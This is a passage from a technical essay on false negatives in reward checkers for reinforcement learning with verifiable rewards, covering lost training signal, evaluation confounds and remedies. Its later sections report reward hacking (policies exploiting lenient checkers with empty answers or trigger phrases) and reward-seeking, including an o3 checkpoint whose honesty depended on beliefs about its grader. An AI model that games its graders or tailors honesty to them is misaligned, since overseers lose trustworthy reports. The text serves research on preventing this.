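Premise 4 is that moving toward the accepted form reduces correctness. In the arithmetic experiments by Egashira and colleagues, most of the models that changed their notation lost almost no accuracy, so evidence for the premise has to come from harder problems with less tidy answers. Such evidence is hard to interpret, because false negatives can lower a model's accuracy even if the model never conforms. A policy that fails to find the accepted form gets no reward for its correct work, so its accuracy can fall because it conforms too little, while a policy that finds the form starts to earn rewards again.

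### Lost signal on hard problems

A policy learns nothing from a group of rollouts if none of them earns a reward. Suppose a policy solves a problem 20 percent of the time. The chance that all eight rollouts in a group are wrong is 0.8⁸, or 17 percent. If the checker rejects half of the correct rollouts, only 10 percent of rollouts earn a reward, and the chance that a group has no rewarded rollouts rises to 0.9⁸, or 43 percent.

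This assumes the checker rejects each correct rollout independently. The loss is greater when rejections depend on the problem. The last column of the table shows a checker that rejects every correct answer on half the problems and none on the other half.

| Chance that a rollout is correct | Groups without a reward, no errors | Half of correct rollouts rejected at random | All correct rollouts rejected on half the problems |
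|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 66% | 82% | 83% |
| 10% | 43% | 66% | 72% |
| 20% | 17% | 43% | 58% |
| 50% | 0.4% | 10% | 50% |
| 80% | almost 0% | 2% | 50% |

Random rejections remove the largest proportion of the signal from the hardest problems. At a 5 percent success rate, the share of groups with at least one reward falls from 34 to 18 percent. At a 50 percent success rate, it falls only from nearly 100 to 90 percent.

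False negatives may also be more common on hard problems. Gupta and Joshi describe a model-based checker that rejected 49.0 percent of correct responses to the hardest quarter of problems and 0.6 percent of those to the easiest quarter. That checker had no reference answers, so its rates probably overstate the difference for ordinary RLVR. Still, Huang and colleagues' audit also found more false negatives on harder problem sets.

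### What the training logs show

Xu and colleagues measured lost signal during training. They trained Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 5,000 difficult problems for 12 passes, with eight rollouts per problem per pass. A rule-based checker assigned the rewards, and language models later regraded the rollouts.

Early in training, the rule-based checker found no correct rollout in about 50 percent of the groups, but the regrading put the true share at 35 percent. The policy had therefore solved the problem in roughly three of every ten groups that the checker marked all wrong, and it learned nothing from those solutions. The difference narrowed later in training.

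These figures are probably worse than usual. The researchers chose problems on which at most a quarter of a stronger model's attempts had passed. The same rule-based checker probably judged those attempts. If so, its false negatives would have made some problems look harder than they were, and selecting for low pass rates would have favored problems that the checker grades badly.

The study also counted groups with mixed rewards, since only these affect the update. However, a false negative can create a mixed group as well as hide one. If all eight rollouts are correct and the checker rejects one, the group looks informative but can only teach form. Counting mixed groups by the checker's own verdicts therefore understates the damage.

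The logs also show that the cumulative share of problems with at least one false negative kept rising, reaching 46.7 percent for Qwen2.5-7B and 50.5 percent for Qwen2.5-Math-7B by the end of training. Xu and colleagues suggest that the models were exploring answer formats that the checker did not recognize. But a cumulative share can never fall, so its rise is compatible with premise 3, the claim that training moves the policy toward the accepted form. Each problem had 96 rollouts over the whole run, and if each rollout had only a 0.65 percent chance of being a false negative, about 47 percent of the problems would have had at least one by the end.

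The share of false negatives at each step is better evidence. It stayed high throughout, averaging about 20 percent of all rollouts. Since only about half of the problems ever had a false negative, false negatives must have made up roughly 40 percent of the rollouts on those problems, on average. The policy evidently did not learn to avoid these rejections completely. It may have learned to avoid some of them, because the false-negative rate among correct rollouts can fall while false negatives remain a constant share of all rollouts. If the policy went from 40 to 60 percent correct while false negatives stayed at 20 percent of rollouts, that rate would have fallen from a half to a third.

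A likely explanation is that these problems shared no accepted answer form that a policy could learn. A policy can learn to put every answer in a box, but it cannot guess that one reference answer reads "Any odd number of participants". Premise 3 seems to hold for general conventions but not for the quirks of individual reference answers.

Xu and colleagues also offer a proof that false negatives slow learning. They measure learning by how far the policy moves in one step, using a standard measure of distance between probability distributions, and conclude that it moves further with correct rewards. The proof has a gap, because it treats the difference between the success rates with and without false negatives as the same at consecutive steps. Distance is also a poor measure of improvement, because a policy can also move far while learning to submit non-answers.

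### Lower final scores

If lost signal only delayed learning, a long enough run would make up for it. Both groups of researchers compared a rule-based checker with a two-stage checker, which consults a small language model when the rules reject an answer. The table shows average test scores, excluding runs in which the policy exploited its checker. The tests differ between rows.

| Study | Training problems | Model | Rules only | Two-stage | Difference |
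|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues | Hard problems with known false negatives | Qwen2.5-7B | 51.82 | 54.46 | 2.64 |
| Xu and colleagues | The same | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 57.17 | 59.97 | 2.80 |
| Huang and colleagues | DeepScaleR | Qwen2.5-7B | 55.0 | 57.3 | 2.3 |
| Huang and colleagues | Skywork-OR1 | Qwen2.5-7B | 58.7 | 60.6 | 1.9 |
| Huang and colleagues | General science | Qwen2.5-7B | 41.4 | 45.0 | 3.6 |

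All five differences favor the checker with fewer false negatives. Huang and colleagues report that more computation did not close the gap on DeepScaleR, which suggests that training with the other checker reaches a lower endpoint and is not just slower. This matters because their two-stage checker took 25.7 percent more training time.

One reply is that the gains are small. On the tests used for DeepScaleR, the untrained model averaged 41.0. Training with the rule-based checker raised that average by 14.0 points, and training with the two-stage checker raised it by 16.3. The tables give one result per setting with no range for variation between runs, and Huang and colleagues report each run's best checkpoint. The 3.6-point difference on the science test amounts to about seven questions. A more accurate checker also does not always help much. Gupta and Joshi mention that xVerify, which classifies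 answers far more accurately than Math-Verify, improved the trained policy by only 0.8 points.

The gain also does not closely track the false-negative rate. On responses from a strong reasoning model, Math-Verify rejected about 6 percent of correct answers to DeepScaleR problems and 53 percent to the science questions, yet the two-stage checker gained 2.3 points for DeepScaleR and 3.6 for the science questions. The comparison is rough because the tests were different, but it gives no reason to expect that halving the false-negative rate would halve the loss.

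Another reply is that every model in the table belongs to the Qwen2.5 family. The whole field has this weakness, since Gupta and Joshi count 46 studies that trained a policy, and 44 of them used a Qwen model. They also mention a much larger loss in a Llama model. Cai and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-3B with injected errors, some of them tied to format, and its score on ARC-Challenge, a multiple-choice science test, fell from 73.9 to 43.9. Gupta and Joshi's summary does not separate the effects of the different errors. Lyu also found that multiple-choice scores depend heavily on how a model presents its answer, so part of the drop may come from a change in presentation.

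The choice of evaluation checker matters most for the results of Xu and colleagues. They built a test, HardVerify-Math, from 250 problems that had each produced at least one false negative, and used a language model to grade it. They graded the other three tests with the same rule-based checker used to train the rules-only policy.

| Test (Qwen2.5-7B) | Evaluation grader | Rules only | Two-stage |
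|---|---|---|---|
| HardVerify-Math | Language model | 58.64 | 68.68 |
| MATH | Rule-based checker | 72.40 | 73.40 |
| AMC | Rule-based checker | 44.58 | 43.37 |
| Olympiad Bench | Rule-based checker | 31.65 | 32.40 |

HardVerify-Math accounts for 95 percent of the average gain. On the other three tests, the policies nearly tied, averaging 49.5 and 49.7. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the difference on these three tests was larger, at 1.6 points, but most of it came from four more correct answers on the AMC, a competition test that, judging by its scores, has only 83 problems.

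The HardVerify-Math gain may be inflated if the two-stage policy learned to write answers that language models accept too readily. The researchers trained their small checker on other language models' verdicts and, according to Gupta and Joshi, do not report its false-positive rate. But the near-tie may hide a real gain, because the rule-based checker could have rejected some of the two-stage policy's correct answers.

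Huang and colleagues provide evidence less open to this objection. After training on DeepScaleR, the rules-only policy scored 15.3 percent on the 2024 AIME and the two-stage policy scored 20.4 percent, averaged over 32 attempts at each problem. AIME answers are whole numbers below 1,000, so there is little notation for an evaluation checker to misread, and this looks like a real difference in solving problems. However, the test has only 30 problems, and the difference was 0.8 points after training on Skywork-OR1.

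### Training on answers that are easy to check

Developers can avoid many false negatives by leaving out problems that a checker grades badly. This fits the problem set to the checker before the policy generates any answers. Xu and colleagues note that developers often exclude problems with verbal answers or complicated formulas from both training and evaluation. Dropping problems that a model never seems to solve can accidentally have the same effect.

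To see the effect of such problems, Xu and colleagues trained the same models on 5,000 random problems from DeepScaleR, where most answers are plain numbers or simple expressions. The rule-based checker assigned the rewards in both runs compared here.

| Model | Test | Trained on easily checked problems | Trained on problems with known false negatives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | HardVerify-Math | 53.01 | 58.64 |
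| Qwen2.5-7B | Average of the other three | 47.9 | 49.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | HardVerify-Math | 55.82 | 62.65 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Average of the other three | 56.9 | 55.3 |

Both models did better on hard-to-check problems after training on similar ones, even though the checker rejected many of their correct answers. Training on badly graded problems of this kind was apparently more useful than training on none. The advantage did not extend reliably to the other tests.

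The two sets differ in more than how easily a program can check their answers. The researchers selected one for difficulty and sampled the other at random. Half of HardVerify-Math also came from Big-Math, the collection that supplied the hard-to-check training problems, so that set had the advantage of familiar sources and styles.

Wen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, report a similar limit for the 32-billion-parameter model from *DAPO*. After training on 17,000 mathematics problems with whole-number answers, the model did no better than the untrained model on Minerva, a test with many physics problems and free-form answers. The researchers attribute this to the mismatch between training and test, but Minerva differs in both subject and answer form, so the result does not show which difference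 mattered.

### Correct reasoning that runs out of space

A length limit can also penalize correct reasoning. A rollout that reaches the limit before giving its answer normally receives zero reward, even if every step was right and a few more lines would have finished the solution. Xu and colleagues set the limit at 4,096 tokens for Qwen2.5-7B and 3,072 for Qwen2.5-Math-7B in their experiments.

Whether a zero reward for a truncated response is a false negative depends on what the reward is meant to measure. If it is meant to measure only the final answer, zero is correct because the response has no final answer. If it is meant to measure reasoning that leads to the right answer, zero is a false negative, and the response is penalized for its length.

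Length, unlike notation, can be closely tied to how a policy solves a problem. Suppose a quick method is right 30 percent of the time and always fits within the limit. A careful method is right 60 percent of the time when it finishes, but only 40 percent of its attempts finish within the limit, whether or not they are on the right track. The quick method is rewarded 30 percent of the time and the careful one 24 percent, so training favors the quick method.

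Suppose the policy starts by using each method half the time. As it switches to the quick method, its average reward under the training limit rises from 27 to 30 percent, but its accuracy with unlimited space falls from 45 to 30 percent. An evaluation with the training limit would miss this loss. Huang and colleagues allowed 8,192 tokens in training and about twice as many in evaluation, so they could have detected such a loss, but they did not look for one.

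The same calculation applies to other properties that a checker rejects. Let c₁ and c₂ be the chances that two ways of answering are correct, and a₁ and a₂ the chances that the checker accepts a correct answer given in each way. If it accepts no wrong answers, training favors the first way when

c₁ × a₁ > c₂ × a₂

and the switch costs correctness if c₁ is also smaller than c₂. The earlier model of form and correctness assumed that c was the same for every form, which rules out this kind of loss.

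A policy may reach the length limit because it is repeating itself rather than reasoning carefully. Gupta and Joshi report that leaving truncated responses out of the update helps when the limit is short but not when it is long. This fits the idea that a short limit cuts off more useful work, while responses that exceed a long limit are more often stuck.

### Evaluation with the training checker

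Experiments by Chang and colleagues showed that an evaluation that uses the training checker can count conformity as ability. Suppose one policy is right 50 percent of the time and writes 98 percent of its correct answers in the accepted form, while another is right 54 percent of the time but writes only 91 percent of its correct answers in that form. Both score about 49 percent, although the second policy is better at mathematics.

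A separate grader that reads both forms would score the policies at 50 and 54 percent. To test premise 4, researchers would also need a control run that differs only in having a checker with no false negatives. If conformity did not reduce accuracy, the policy trained with the faulty checker would score higher on that checker but match the control on the separate grader. If conformity did reduce accuracy, that policy would score below the control on the separate grader. Comparing the trained policy only with its starting point is not enough, because it may have improved while learning less than it could have.

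A separate grader also makes mistakes. Gupta and Joshi found that the same training method gets different scores in papers that use different graders, and they recommend reporting the evaluation grader separately from the training checker. A language model used as the grader may be too lenient, so people should check a sample of its verdicts, including some on answers that both it and the training checker reject.

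Even a perfect grader of final answers would miss a decline in reasoning that still led to the right answer. Wen and colleagues therefore graded the reasoning itself. The common measure pass@K counts a problem as solved if any of K attempts reaches the right answer. Their version also requires the reasoning in that attempt to be correct. They had an 8-billion-parameter model judge each chain of reasoning several times, and they manually inspected problems that passed the ordinary measure but not theirs.

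The untrained model caught up with the *DAPO* model on ordinary pass@K as the number of attempts grew, and sometimes overtook it. When the reasoning had to be correct too, the *DAPO* model stayed ahead on the 2024 and 2025 AIME at every number of attempts up to 1,024. The untrained model had often reached the right whole-number answer through faulty reasoning. Answer-only rewards had therefore improved the reasoning as well as the answers. The judge is itself a reasoning model and may be biased toward text in a familiar style, but the manual inspections found real errors in the reasoning it rejected.

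Their explanation is that correct reasoning reaches the right answer more often than faulty reasoning, so rewarding right answers favors correct reasoning on average. False negatives weaken this effect but rarely reverse it. Suppose correct reasoning reaches the right answer 90 percent of the time and faulty reasoning 10 percent. For the two to receive equal average reward, a checker would have to reject about 89 percent of the right answers reached by correct reasoning while accepting all those reached by faulty reasoning.

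The *DAPO* model gave whole-number answers, so its checker had few chances to reject correct work. The experiment shows that an answer-only reward need not damage reasoning, but it does not test the effect of a checker that regularly makes this error.

### From a checker's habits to pleasing the grader

Putting answers in a box is a narrow habit, but a larger worry is that many such habits could develop into a general aim of producing whatever the grader rewards. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) calls this reward-seeking. A reward-seeking model represents its grader and adjusts its behavior to what it believes the grader will reward. The paper distinguishes this from exploiting a grader through a learned trick, such as always marking difficult tests to be skipped, which a model can do without reasoning about rewards.

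The researchers tested for reward-seeking by changing a model's beliefs. They trained one copy of the model on invented documents in which graders reward list comprehensions, a compact way of building lists in Python, while some other authority prefers ordinary loops. A second copy read documents with the preferences reversed. The other authority was the user, OpenAI's leadership or a fictional European regulation. The researchers then asked both copies to write code and calculated

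grader gap = (share of comprehensions when the grader prefers them) − (share when the grader prefers loops)

If the first copy used comprehensions 70 percent of the time and the second 40 percent, the gap would be 30 points in the grader's favor. The opposing authority is essential because a model that learns only about the grader's preference might assume that the user shares it and follow it for the user's sake, as the accompanying paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), explains.

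The researchers applied this test to several checkpoints from a training run of OpenAI's o3 without safety training. The grader gap tended to grow from early to late checkpoints, while similar gaps between pairs of other authorities stayed close to zero. In another test, the model had promised not to use a restricted tool but needed it to finish a task. The late checkpoint's honesty depended much more on what it believed the grader rewarded than the early checkpoint's did.

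To check the method, they measured a version of the open model gpt-oss-120b that Redwood Research had trained to exploit its rewards. Its gap was 86 points, compared with 33 for the unmodified model. The gap changed much less in another model, Kimi K2.5, on which the same kind of training seemed to have been less effective.

Such a tendency would make premise 4 more serious. If a model predicts that its grader will reward a rounded decimal, it may give one to a user who needs the exact fraction. But the o3 study compared different amounts of training, not different rates of false negatives, so a larger gap at late checkpoints could come from false positives, correct verdicts, or more experience of being graded.

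The finding may not apply to every model. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) repeated the test on published checkpoints of the open model Olmo 3 from before and after RLVR and did not find the effect. This was a course project on a different training run, so it does not refute the o3 result. However, in the experiments by Egashira and colleagues, a model from the same family adapted to rules about notation, so a model can apparently conform to a checker without developing a measurable aim of pleasing graders.

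Variety in training may help explain the difference. The toy model in *Physics of RL* suggests that more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely, even if the model being trained rarely reasons about rewards at first. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, gives a mathematical framework for why traits spread during training. The framework quantifies training pressures, so researchers could use it to test hypotheses like this one.

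If the toy model is right, false negatives with different causes might encourage reward-seeking more than false negatives from one consistent rule. A policy can satisfy checkers that all require a boxed answer by always boxing, but when one requires a box, another a decimal and a third an unstated function name, it gains more from working out what each grader requires. Neither work isolates false negatives, so this remains a hypothesis. A direct test would train the same model separately with exact checkers, with one consistent faulty rule and with many different faulty rules, then compare the grader gaps.

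### When conformity costs correctness

Premise 4 fails when the accepted form can express the same answer, the policy can already produce that form, and training lasts long enough for the policy to adopt it. Replacing displayed formulas with plain text meets these conditions, but the time this switch takes can still lower the final score when the amount of training is fixed.

The premise holds when the accepted way of answering is also less often right. This can happen when a tight length limit favors a quick method over a careful one. It can also happen when a test's expected output is wrong, because only a program that repeats the mistake can pass. Requiring a rounded answer is a milder case, since rounding can introduce mistakes.

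When the policy cannot find an answer form that the grader accepts, its correct work never earns a reward. This may be the main harm for problems whose reference answers have unpredictable wording. Leaving those problems out of training prevents the false negatives, but the policy gets no practice on them.

The lower scores in the experiments by Xu and colleagues and Huang and colleagues could come from conformity or from lost signal, and neither study tracked how the form of the policy's answers changed. If conformity lowered the scores, the rules-only policy should have solved problems less reliably as it adopted the accepted forms. If lost signal lowered them, the gap should be concentrated on problems similar to the ones where the checker kept rejecting correct answers.

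## Reducing false rejections without accepting wrong answers

A more lenient checker rejects fewer correct answers but may also accept more wrong ones, so the right remedy depends on what causes the false rejections. Gupta and Joshi found no remedy shown to handle random, systematic and exploitable errors together. Most had been tested against only one of the three.

| Remedy | What it removes | Cost | Main objection |
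|---|---|---|---|
| Repair the checker's rules | Systematic false negatives caused by notation and layout | A little programming | It covers only the forms that someone thought of |
| Ask a second checker about rejections | False negatives of many forms | 6 to 26 percent more training time | It can add exploitable false positives |
| Correct the gradient | The effect of random errors on the average update | Labeled responses for estimating error rates | It changes no individual verdict |
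| Repair tests and reference answers | Errors caused by a faulty key | Expert time or many model calls | It covers only the problems that someone audits |

### Repairing the rules

Rewritten reference answers, like the ones Xin used to audit checkers, can serve as regression tests for a checker, rerun after every change to see whether the change broke anything. Before training, a developer rewrites reference answers from the actual problem set and runs the checker on the rewritten versions. The simplest test compares each reference answer with itself, and even that would have exposed the evaluation program that rejected about 6 percent of its own references.

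Some of the rewrites should change the answer's meaning, because a fix for false rejections can make the grader accept wrong answers. For example, a rule that deletes units would treat "3 minutes" and "3 hours" as equal. Anyone who adds a tolerance for rounded decimals should also test a whole number above 10,000 that is off by one, since the tolerance might accept it.

These tests take little compute because rules run quickly, but the rewritten references miss some of the forms a policy would produce. Developers can fill some of these gaps by adding to the tests every wrongly rejected response they find during training. No practical set of rules will cover every answer written in ordinary language.

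Some false negatives disappear if the prompt states the required form. If it asks for a fraction in lowest terms, rejecting 12/36 is correct, and the policy doesn't have to lose rewards to learn the rule. Likewise, the model began to solve the programming task with the hidden error message after one sentence was added to the prompt.

However, the instruction can give away part of the solution, as when a prompt asks for an interval and so reveals that the answer is one. A policy trained to answer in one form may also keep using it when a user asks for another, as the models that learned to box their answers did. Asking for different forms on different problems might prevent this, if the checker enforces each one.

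Developers should also record parsing failures separately from wrong answers. The homework system STACK returns an unreadable entry without taking off marks, and a training checker can similarly return "no verdict" as a third result. Logging these cases by answer type takes almost no effort and helps developers find which rule needs repair.

It is harder to decide what reward an unreadable answer should get. The earlier group of eight rollouts had two accepted correct answers, two rejected correct ones and four wrong ones. If the checker rejected the two correct answers because it could not parse them, and they get a reward of zero, each has an advantage of −0.58. If the pipeline leaves them out instead, the other six have a mean reward of 1/3 and a standard deviation of 0.47. The accepted answers then have an advantage of +1.41 and the wrong ones −0.71, while the unreadable ones have no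 effect on the update.

This protects correct work, but it also makes an unreadable answer better than a wrong one. A policy could learn to write unreadable answers whenever it is likely to fail. STACK avoids this because students get no credit until they enter something readable. The closest equivalent in training is to let the policy restate its answer once, with zero reward if the checker still can't read it. That takes extra computation, and the policy might change its answer as well as its notation, as some students did when given repeated attempts. A simpler option is to send unreadable answers to a second checker.

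### Asking a second checker about rejections

Rule-based checkers for mathematics seldom accept wrong answers when the answers are short, so the answers they accept need little review. In a two-stage design, the rule-based checker grades every response, and a language model reviews only the rejected ones. Huang and colleagues found that this raised recall by about 3 points over rules alone and kept precision above 98 percent. A small language model alone could do worse than the combination because it sometimes overthought answers that the rules handled easily.

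The extra computation depends on how much text the second checker generates. Huang and colleagues used a reasoning model with 1.5 billion parameters, which works through each case before giving a verdict, and training took 25.7 percent longer. Xu and colleagues report an overhead of 6 percent for TinyV, which has the same number of parameters but outputs just "True" or "False". They also trained a version that analyzed each answer first, but found it too slow for practical use.

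TinyV takes the problem, the reference answer and the policy's answer as input. To train it, Xu and colleagues combined real rejections from their audit with variants that a larger model wrote, such as approximations and alternative expressions. Language models labeled all 638,000 examples, and the researchers trained TinyV on 159,000 of them, half with correct answers and half with wrong ones. During policy training, the share of rejected answers that are correct may be far below half, so a checker trained on this mixture could accept too many wrong answers.

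Suppose the policy writes 1,000 responses, 500 correct and 500 wrong. The rules reject 14 percent of the correct ones and accept no wrong ones. The second checker then accepts 80 percent of the correct answers that the rules rejected and 5 percent of the wrong answers.

| | Rules alone | Rules and second checker |
|---|---|---|
| Correct responses accepted | 430 | 430 + 56 = 486 |
| Correct responses rejected | 70 | 14 |
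| Wrong responses accepted | 0 | 25 |
| False-negative rate | 14% | 2.8% |
| False-positive rate | 0% | 5% |
| Youden's J | 0.86 | 0.92 |

Of the 81 answers that the second checker accepts, 56 are correct, a precision of 69 percent. This is realistic, since the small reasoning model used by Huang and colleagues had a precision of 70 percent on DeepScaleR answers that Math-Verify had not accepted, although it recovered only half of the correct answers. General-verifier, a model trained for checking, recovered 80 percent of them with a precision of 90 percent.

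The second checker has a higher Youden's J regardless of how often the policy is right, but its effect on training depends on the policy's accuracy. For the same error rates, the next table shows the average difference in GRPO advantage between correct and wrong rollouts in groups of eight, where a larger difference means faster learning.

| How often the policy is right | Share of rewards that go to wrong answers | Difference with rules alone | Difference with second checker |
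|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 49% | 2.15 | 2.16 |
| 50% | 5% | 1.61 | 1.71 |
| 90% | 0.6% | 1.77 | 2.10 |

On problems that the policy usually solves, the second checker makes real mistakes stand out more. On the hardest problems it has almost no benefit, because about half the rewards go to wrong answers. A developer could therefore accept a fairly lenient second checker for easy problems but would need a stricter one for hard problems. The tradeoff is better if the rules reject far more than 14 percent of correct answers, as they did on the problems Xu and colleagues chose.

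The table assumes that the new false positives are random. Suppose instead that the second checker accepts any response containing a certain phrase, which 5 percent of wrong responses include at first. Each time a wrong response with the phrase passes in a group where others fail, the update makes the phrase more likely. If every wrong response eventually contains it, the false-positive rate reaches 100 percent and J falls to −0.03. Training can get worse even though J was 0.92 when the developer measured it. This fits the collapse that Huang and colleagues saw after making their checker more accurate on a fixed set of answers.

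Developers can block simple exploits with a rule that rejects answers without mathematical content before they reach the second checker. In a study by Gupta and Joshi, five of ten training runs on MATH collapsed, and 88 percent of the false positives were empty responses. They also fine-tuned their judge on text that had fooled it. Across ten runs, the average number of false positives fell from 655 to 42, and the fine-tuned judges prevented all eight collapses seen on two sets of problems. A new search still found text that these judges wrongly accepted 9 to 31 percent of the time. This training helps against known weaknesses, but a policy may still find new ones.

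Another way to use a second model is to combine a reward model's continuous scores with the checker's pass-or-fail verdicts. *Hybrid Reinforcement* (Tao, Kulikov and colleagues, 2026) proposes this because checkers give alternative answers too little credit. When the checker rejects every answer in a group, the scores could still rank a correct answer above the wrong ones. But they would also bring back some of the reward-hacking risk that led developers to choose rule-based checkers.

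### Correcting the gradient

A developer who knows how often a checker errs, but not on which answers, can correct the average update without changing the verdicts. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) derives two such corrections. Both treat errors as random, with a false-negative rate n and a false-positive rate f.

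The backward correction replaces each reward with a value that equals the oracle reward on average. As in the analysis by Rad and colleagues, a correct response earns an average of 1 − n and a wrong one f. The average reward is therefore f + J × r\*, where r\* is the oracle reward (1 or 0) and J is again 1 − n − f. Solving for r\* gives the corrected reward for an observed reward r:

(r − f) / J

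An accepted response therefore gets (1 − f)/J and a rejected one gets −f/J. With the two-stage checker from the example, these values are 1.03 and −0.054. A correct response averages 0.972 × 1.03 − 0.028 × 0.054 = 1, and a wrong one averages 0.05 × 1.03 − 0.95 × 0.054 = 0, as intended. Dividing by a small J also magnifies random variation in the rewards, tenfold when J is 0.1.

The forward correction instead weights the responses so that the average update points in the same direction as it would with an oracle reward. One set of weights that does this is n for an accepted response and −(1 − n) for a rejected one. The average weight is then

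- for a correct response: (1 − n) × n − n × (1 − n) = 0
- for a wrong response: f × n − (1 − f) × (1 − n) = −J

The update makes wrong responses less likely, which makes correct ones more likely because the probabilities must add up to one. The false-positive rate appears only in J, which sets the size of the update, so the developer needs only n to get the direction right.

Cai and colleagues estimate n during training by having a small language model recheck some of the rejected answers, about 10 percent according to Gupta and Joshi. In the worked example, the rules reject 570 responses, so a tenth of them would include about 7 correct and 50 wrong ones. The language model would accept about 8 of these 57, which implies a false-negative rate of 16 percent, close to the true 14. But if the policy got only 100 of 1,000 responses right, the estimate would be about 40 percent, because most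 of the answers the language model accepted would be wrong. The estimate is therefore least reliable early in training and on hard problems.

Gupta and Joshi report that when false negatives depended on format, the forward correction scored 31.2, compared with 20.4 without correction. This is encouraging because the correction assumes that errors are random, and these were not. With real checkers, the two corrections gained only 1.2 to 2.8 points over a rule-based reward.

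Neither correction can remove the incentive to write answers in a form the grader accepts, because both use only the grader's verdict and so treat a rejected correct answer like a wrong one. The gain in the format experiment may instead come from the size of the updates, or from re-estimating the error rate as the policy changed its notation.

The standard GRPO calculation also cancels the backward correction, because subtracting the group's mean removes any constant added to the rewards and dividing by the standard deviation removes any positive factor. Gupta and Joshi note that both corrections therefore have to be applied after this normalization. El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues (*Noise-corrected GRPO*, 2025) keep the corrected rewards but replace the standard deviation with an estimate of what it would be without grading errors. They also apply the correction to Dr. GRPO, which does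 not divide by the standard deviation.

The researchers tested the correction using a reward model to grade answers to the school math problems in GSM8K. To measure the reward model's error rates, they set aside a fifth of the training problems and changed numbers in half of the correct answers to create wrong ones. The reward model, AceMath-7B-RM, rejected 39.2 percent of the correct answers and accepted 2.0 percent of the altered ones. When Llama-3.2-1B was trained on its grades with Dr. GRPO, the correction raised accuracy from 52.5 to 59.2 percent. A policy's own mistakes may be harder to spot than altered numbers, so the actual false-positive rate could have been higher.

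The reason for the gain is less clear. El Mansouri and colleagues used the same pair of error rates for every problem, so in Dr. GRPO, after the mean is subtracted, the correction only divides every advantage by J. This gives the reward more influence relative to the KL penalty but doesn't change which responses the update favors. A developer could do much the same by lowering the penalty and using larger steps. In a test with artificial errors, a Llama model trained with the correction scored 71.0 percent, compared with 65.7 percent when trained with perfect rewards. The researchers suggest that the correction also acts as regularization, but the original penalty or step size may have been a poor choice.

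The results for standard GRPO are also uncertain. By the researchers' own argument, applying the reward correction without the new standard deviation should change nothing. But in one comparison that did this, accuracy with one reward model fell from 76.5 to 72.8 percent, so differences between runs must be substantial. The full correction reached 79.1 percent, a gain of 2.6 points, which is smaller than the 3.7-point drop.

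The forward correction fails more fundamentally when reference answers are wrong. Zhu and Kang gave it the true error rate on a set in which half the labels were wrong, and it still did no better than ordinary GRPO. The checker rejects every correct answer to a mislabeled problem, so the average error rate describes neither those problems nor the correctly labeled ones. If J is negative because the label matches a common mistake, scaling the update cannot reverse its direction. Models trained with the correction on database questions with real annotation errors were still 5.1 to 16.3 percent less accurate than models trained on repaired data.

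### Repairing tests and reference answers

Zhu and Kang sampled 20 answers from a published set of labels that were supposed to be wrong and found that 8 were correct. So they asked GPT-5 Pro to list every correct answer to each problem, then compared the labels with the list, first using Math-Verify and then a GPT-5 judge. They checked samples of the judge's verdicts by hand and added any errors they found to its instructions. They found no errors in the final sample of 100, which puts the likely error rate at no more than about 3 percent. The original reference was missing a valid answer for 9.0 percent of the problems.

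Developers could use the same procedure to complete the references in a training set, but mistakes would then do more harm. Zhu and Kang only wanted to remove correct answers from a set of wrong ones, so a mistake by GPT-5 Pro lost them a problem. In a list of references, the same mistake would make the grader reward a wrong answer every time the problem came up. Any added reference needs an independent check.

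For the database questions, one researcher proposed a correction and a second checked it, and they repeated this until the query passed. A third person settled disagreements, which arose only twice in 600 examples. Manual repair is slow, but the accuracy gains mentioned earlier came from just those 600 examples, so a small repaired set can be worth the effort.

Tests that reject correct programs and tests that accept wrong ones need different repairs. A developer can find the first kind by running the test suite on several correct solutions that make different choices, as Wrenn and colleagues did with student assignments. If a problem has several valid outputs, the suite needs a special judge, a program that checks whether an output is valid. When looking for tests that accept wrong programs, it helps to start with the problems where the untrained model already exploits a gap. Sampling from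 that model found such problems in MBPP, and Gupta and Joshi report that repairing the 18 worst suites removed about half of the false positives.

Automated repair can be inexpensive when a program checks each proposed test. In one trial described by Gupta and Joshi, it fixed 9 of 11 exploitable programming tasks for $3.60. That price doesn't include finding the faulty tasks or checking whether the new tests accept other correct solutions. For agents that use tools, tightening the graders and the environment around them reduced the exploit rate from 6.5 to 0.8 percent without lowering the success rate. Most of that work was done in evaluations, so its effect on training is less certain.

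### Measuring errors during training

A checker's error rates can change even if its code doesn't. Gupta and Joshi cite a checker without reference answers that caught 68 percent of wrong responses from weaker models but only 17 percent from stronger ones. They only hypothesize a similar decline for checkers with reference answers. False negatives can also go unobserved when the policy stops using the answer forms that the checker wrongly rejects.

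Developers should therefore measure errors on the policy's own responses from the start. A practical method is to sample accepted and rejected responses separately at regular intervals and have people or a stronger model regrade them. Suppose a checker accepts 400 of 1,000 rollouts and rejects 600, and the developer regrades 200 of each. If 2 of the accepted sample are wrong and 20 of the rejected sample are correct, the full set contains about 4 false positives and 60 false negatives. The rates are then

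- false-negative rate: 60 / (60 + 396) = 13 percent
- false-positive rate: 4 / (4 + 540) = 0.7 percent

Small samples can be misleading, especially for rare errors. A formula from El Mansouri and colleagues gives a cautious estimate of how many labeled responses are enough. Under this formula, estimating a J of 0.86 to within 20 percent of its value, with 95 percent confidence, takes about 300 correct and 300 wrong responses. Estimating it to within 10 percent takes about 1,200 of each.

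The developer can also plot the oracle reward from the regraded responses beside the training reward. If the training reward rises while the oracle reward falls, the policy is probably exploiting the checker, and the developer can stop the run. Using the oracle's verdicts for some training steps can limit the damage, but in the experiments by Egashira and colleagues, the policy kept producing the text that triggered the error.

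Gupta and Joshi recommend that every training report include enough detail to reproduce the checker's errors. The table summarizes the items that apply to training with reference answers or tests.

| Subject | What to report | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|
| Checker | Name, version, settings, method of extracting answers, and which answers it can handle | Two settings of the same library can disagree on half of the inputs |
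| Evaluation grader | The same details, separately from the training checker | A shared grader can count conformity as ability |
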